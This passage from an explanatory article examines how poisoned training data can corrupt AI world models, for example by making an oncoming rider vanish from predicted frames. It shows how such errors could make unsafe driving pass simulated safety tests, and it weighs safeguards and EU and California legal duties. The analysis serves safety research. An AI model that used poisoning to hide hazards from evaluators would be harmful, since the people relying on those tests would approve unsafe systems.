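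Some of General Intuition's data comes from bots rather than users. MIRA, a playable world model of the car-football game *Rocket League*, learned from 10,000 hours of play by publicly available bots. The company developed it with partners including Epic Games and the research lab Kyutai.

These companies' use of world models is documented, and poisoned world models have made simulated robots fail in experiments. But no public report appears to trace a real accident to a corrupted game clip.

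### A faulty world as a test

A corrupted world model can do harm even if developers use it only to test whether a system is safe, and not to train the system. Waymo's engineers, for example, can replay a recorded drive to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. If the world model wrongly removed an oncoming rider, as the poisoned model in the BadDreamer experiment did, going ahead would look safe in the replay.

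Suppose a car fails to give way to a rider in 5% of encounters, and its developer accepts a failure rate of up to 1%. In 1,000 simulated encounters, the faulty world model makes the rider vanish 900 times, and the developer counts each of those runs as safe. The car fails in about 5 of the other 100, so its measured failure rate is 0.5% and it passes. Running 10,000 encounters would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 5%.

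Liu and colleagues call this general problem a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong prediction makes a dangerous action look certified as safe. The error is harder to notice if the developer also trained the driving system in the same world model, because the system may have learned that riders disappear and the test would appear to confirm that behavior as correct.

Wang and colleagues, in their October 2026 survey of world-model safety, propose comparing the world model with an independent simulator or a controlled test site. Both evaluate the same set of possible plans from the same starting point. The cost of the world model's mistake is then

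U(τ*) − U(τ̂),

where τ̂ is the plan that the world model prefers, τ* is the best safe plan according to the independent reference, and U is a plan's score in that reference. If giving way scores 8 and going ahead scores 2, a world model that prefers going ahead has made a mistake worth 6 points. The comparison helps only if the reference does not share the world model's error.

It is documented that Waymo uses its simulator as a benchmark, and experiments have shown that poisoning can hide a hazard from a world model. That such poisoning could lead to the approval of an unsafe vehicle is an inference.

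### From a wrong prediction to real harm

The survey separates four levels of evidence because a failure at one level does not necessarily cause a failure at the next. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the poisoning experiments described earlier.

| Level | What researchers measure | How far poisoning experiments have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | whether the model predicts the right future | a rider vanishes from the predicted frames |
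| Planning | whether the error changes the choice of plan | the planned path continues when the car should give way |
| Behaviour | what happens when the system acts | simulated agents fail at their tasks |
| Real operation | whether people or software notice, intervene and recover, including after updates | no demonstration of harm in a deployed system |

To connect the first two levels, Wang and colleagues define a decision-critical error. Let G(M, z, A) be the list of safety judgments that follow from model M in situation z for a set of plans A. The error is decision-critical if replacing a reference model M with another model M′ changes that list:

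G(M, z, A) ≠ G(M′, z, A).

For example, suppose a plan is acceptable only if it leaves at least one metre between a car and a cyclist. Going ahead would actually leave 0.5 metres, and waiting would leave 3. One model overestimates both distances by 0.4 metres, so it predicts 0.9 metres for going ahead and still rejects that plan. A second model is right about waiting but overestimates the distance for going ahead by 0.6 metres, so it predicts 1.1 metres and accepts the plan. The second model has the smaller average error, 0.3 metres compared with 0.4, but only its error changes the decision.

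In a 2020 experiment cited in the survey, researchers deliberately altered a model used to balance a pole on a cart so that the controller performed much worse, although the model fitted recorded data as well as before. They changed the model's weights directly, so the result does not show that an attacker with access only to the data could do the same.

Poisoning could also sustain itself. A poisoned agent's bad actions would produce new records, and the next model would learn from them. Wang and colleagues found experiments on separate parts of this loop, but none that followed an attack through the whole loop. They also found little evidence from systems that developers had monitored through repeated updates.

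### Why the risk may be modest

Most errors in a training set will probably never hurt anyone. Later training on good data can outweigh an error, especially one about something common. By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, so the company has a lot of real driving to compare with its simulations. An error in how a simulated elephant walks may make no difference if the car stops for it anyway.

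Corrupted predictions do not always change what a system does. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers directly damaged the predicted futures inside LingBot-VA, a robot-control model, and its performance hardly changed. LingBot-VA reacts mainly to what it observes. Attacks on the observations of a different system, which plans ahead, did impair that system's performance.

A developer can also add a safety system that does not rely on the world model. A shield, for example, blocks any command that breaks a fixed rule, such as never moving towards an obstacle that a distance sensor has detected. If later training, real-world tests and a shield each miss 10% of dangerous errors, and their misses are independent, one dangerous error in 1,000 gets past all three.

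This argument is weakest in assuming that the safeguards fail independently. A shield that uses the same camera or map as the planner can miss the same obstacle. If all three safeguards missed exactly the same errors, one error in ten would still get through. An alarm is also useless if it comes too late for the car to stop. The survey cites a test on a real quadcopter in which a world model helped detect unexpected forces, but detecting a problem does not mean the aircraft can recover from it.

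Real-world tests are also weakest where simulation is most useful. Waymo simulates tornadoes and other extreme events because its cars can hardly ever record them, which also means that ordinary driving will seldom reveal errors in those simulations.

A safety system can create bad training data while preventing an accident. Suppose a robot's planner chooses "forward" in front of a glass door and the safety system replaces the command with "stop". If the log pairs the planner's choice with the result, it will pair "forward" with an unbroken door. A world model trained on that log may learn that moving towards glass doors is safe. The developer can avoid this by recording the command that the robot carried out.

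The argument that the risk is modest is therefore strongest for common errors in systems with plenty of real data and separate sensors. It is weaker for robots with only minutes of real-world training and for rare events that developers can test only in simulation.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act mentions data poisoning directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data or pre-trained components. Article 10 addresses low-quality data by requiring these systems' datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

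These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and exam grading, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

They also do not fully cover the four paths. The Act does not list game-world generators or ordinary chat moderation as high-risk uses. Cars come under separate vehicle-safety law, and the high-risk requirements do not apply to them directly, but the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

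California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and made publicly available to Californians, whether free or paid. Developers must publish a summary of the training data on their websites. The summary has to cover, among other things:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and roughly how many items they contain
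- whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- how the developer cleaned or changed it, and why
- when the developer collected it and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law requires disclosure but sets no standard for data quality. A developer doesn't have to search for poisoned data, name individual contributors or report how many bad items a filter missed. Roblox's disclosure, for example, lists user activity among its data sources, but a reader could not use it to find a group of accounts that had uploaded false recordings.

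AB 2013 also exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity. The law would probably not cover a simulator that a company uses only internally, as Waymo appears to use its world model, because the public cannot use it. It would probably not cover a moderation classifier that only labels messages either, since the classifier does not generate content. If General Intuition released a playable world model to the public in California, the company would probably have to publish a summary of the training data, including any Medal clips.
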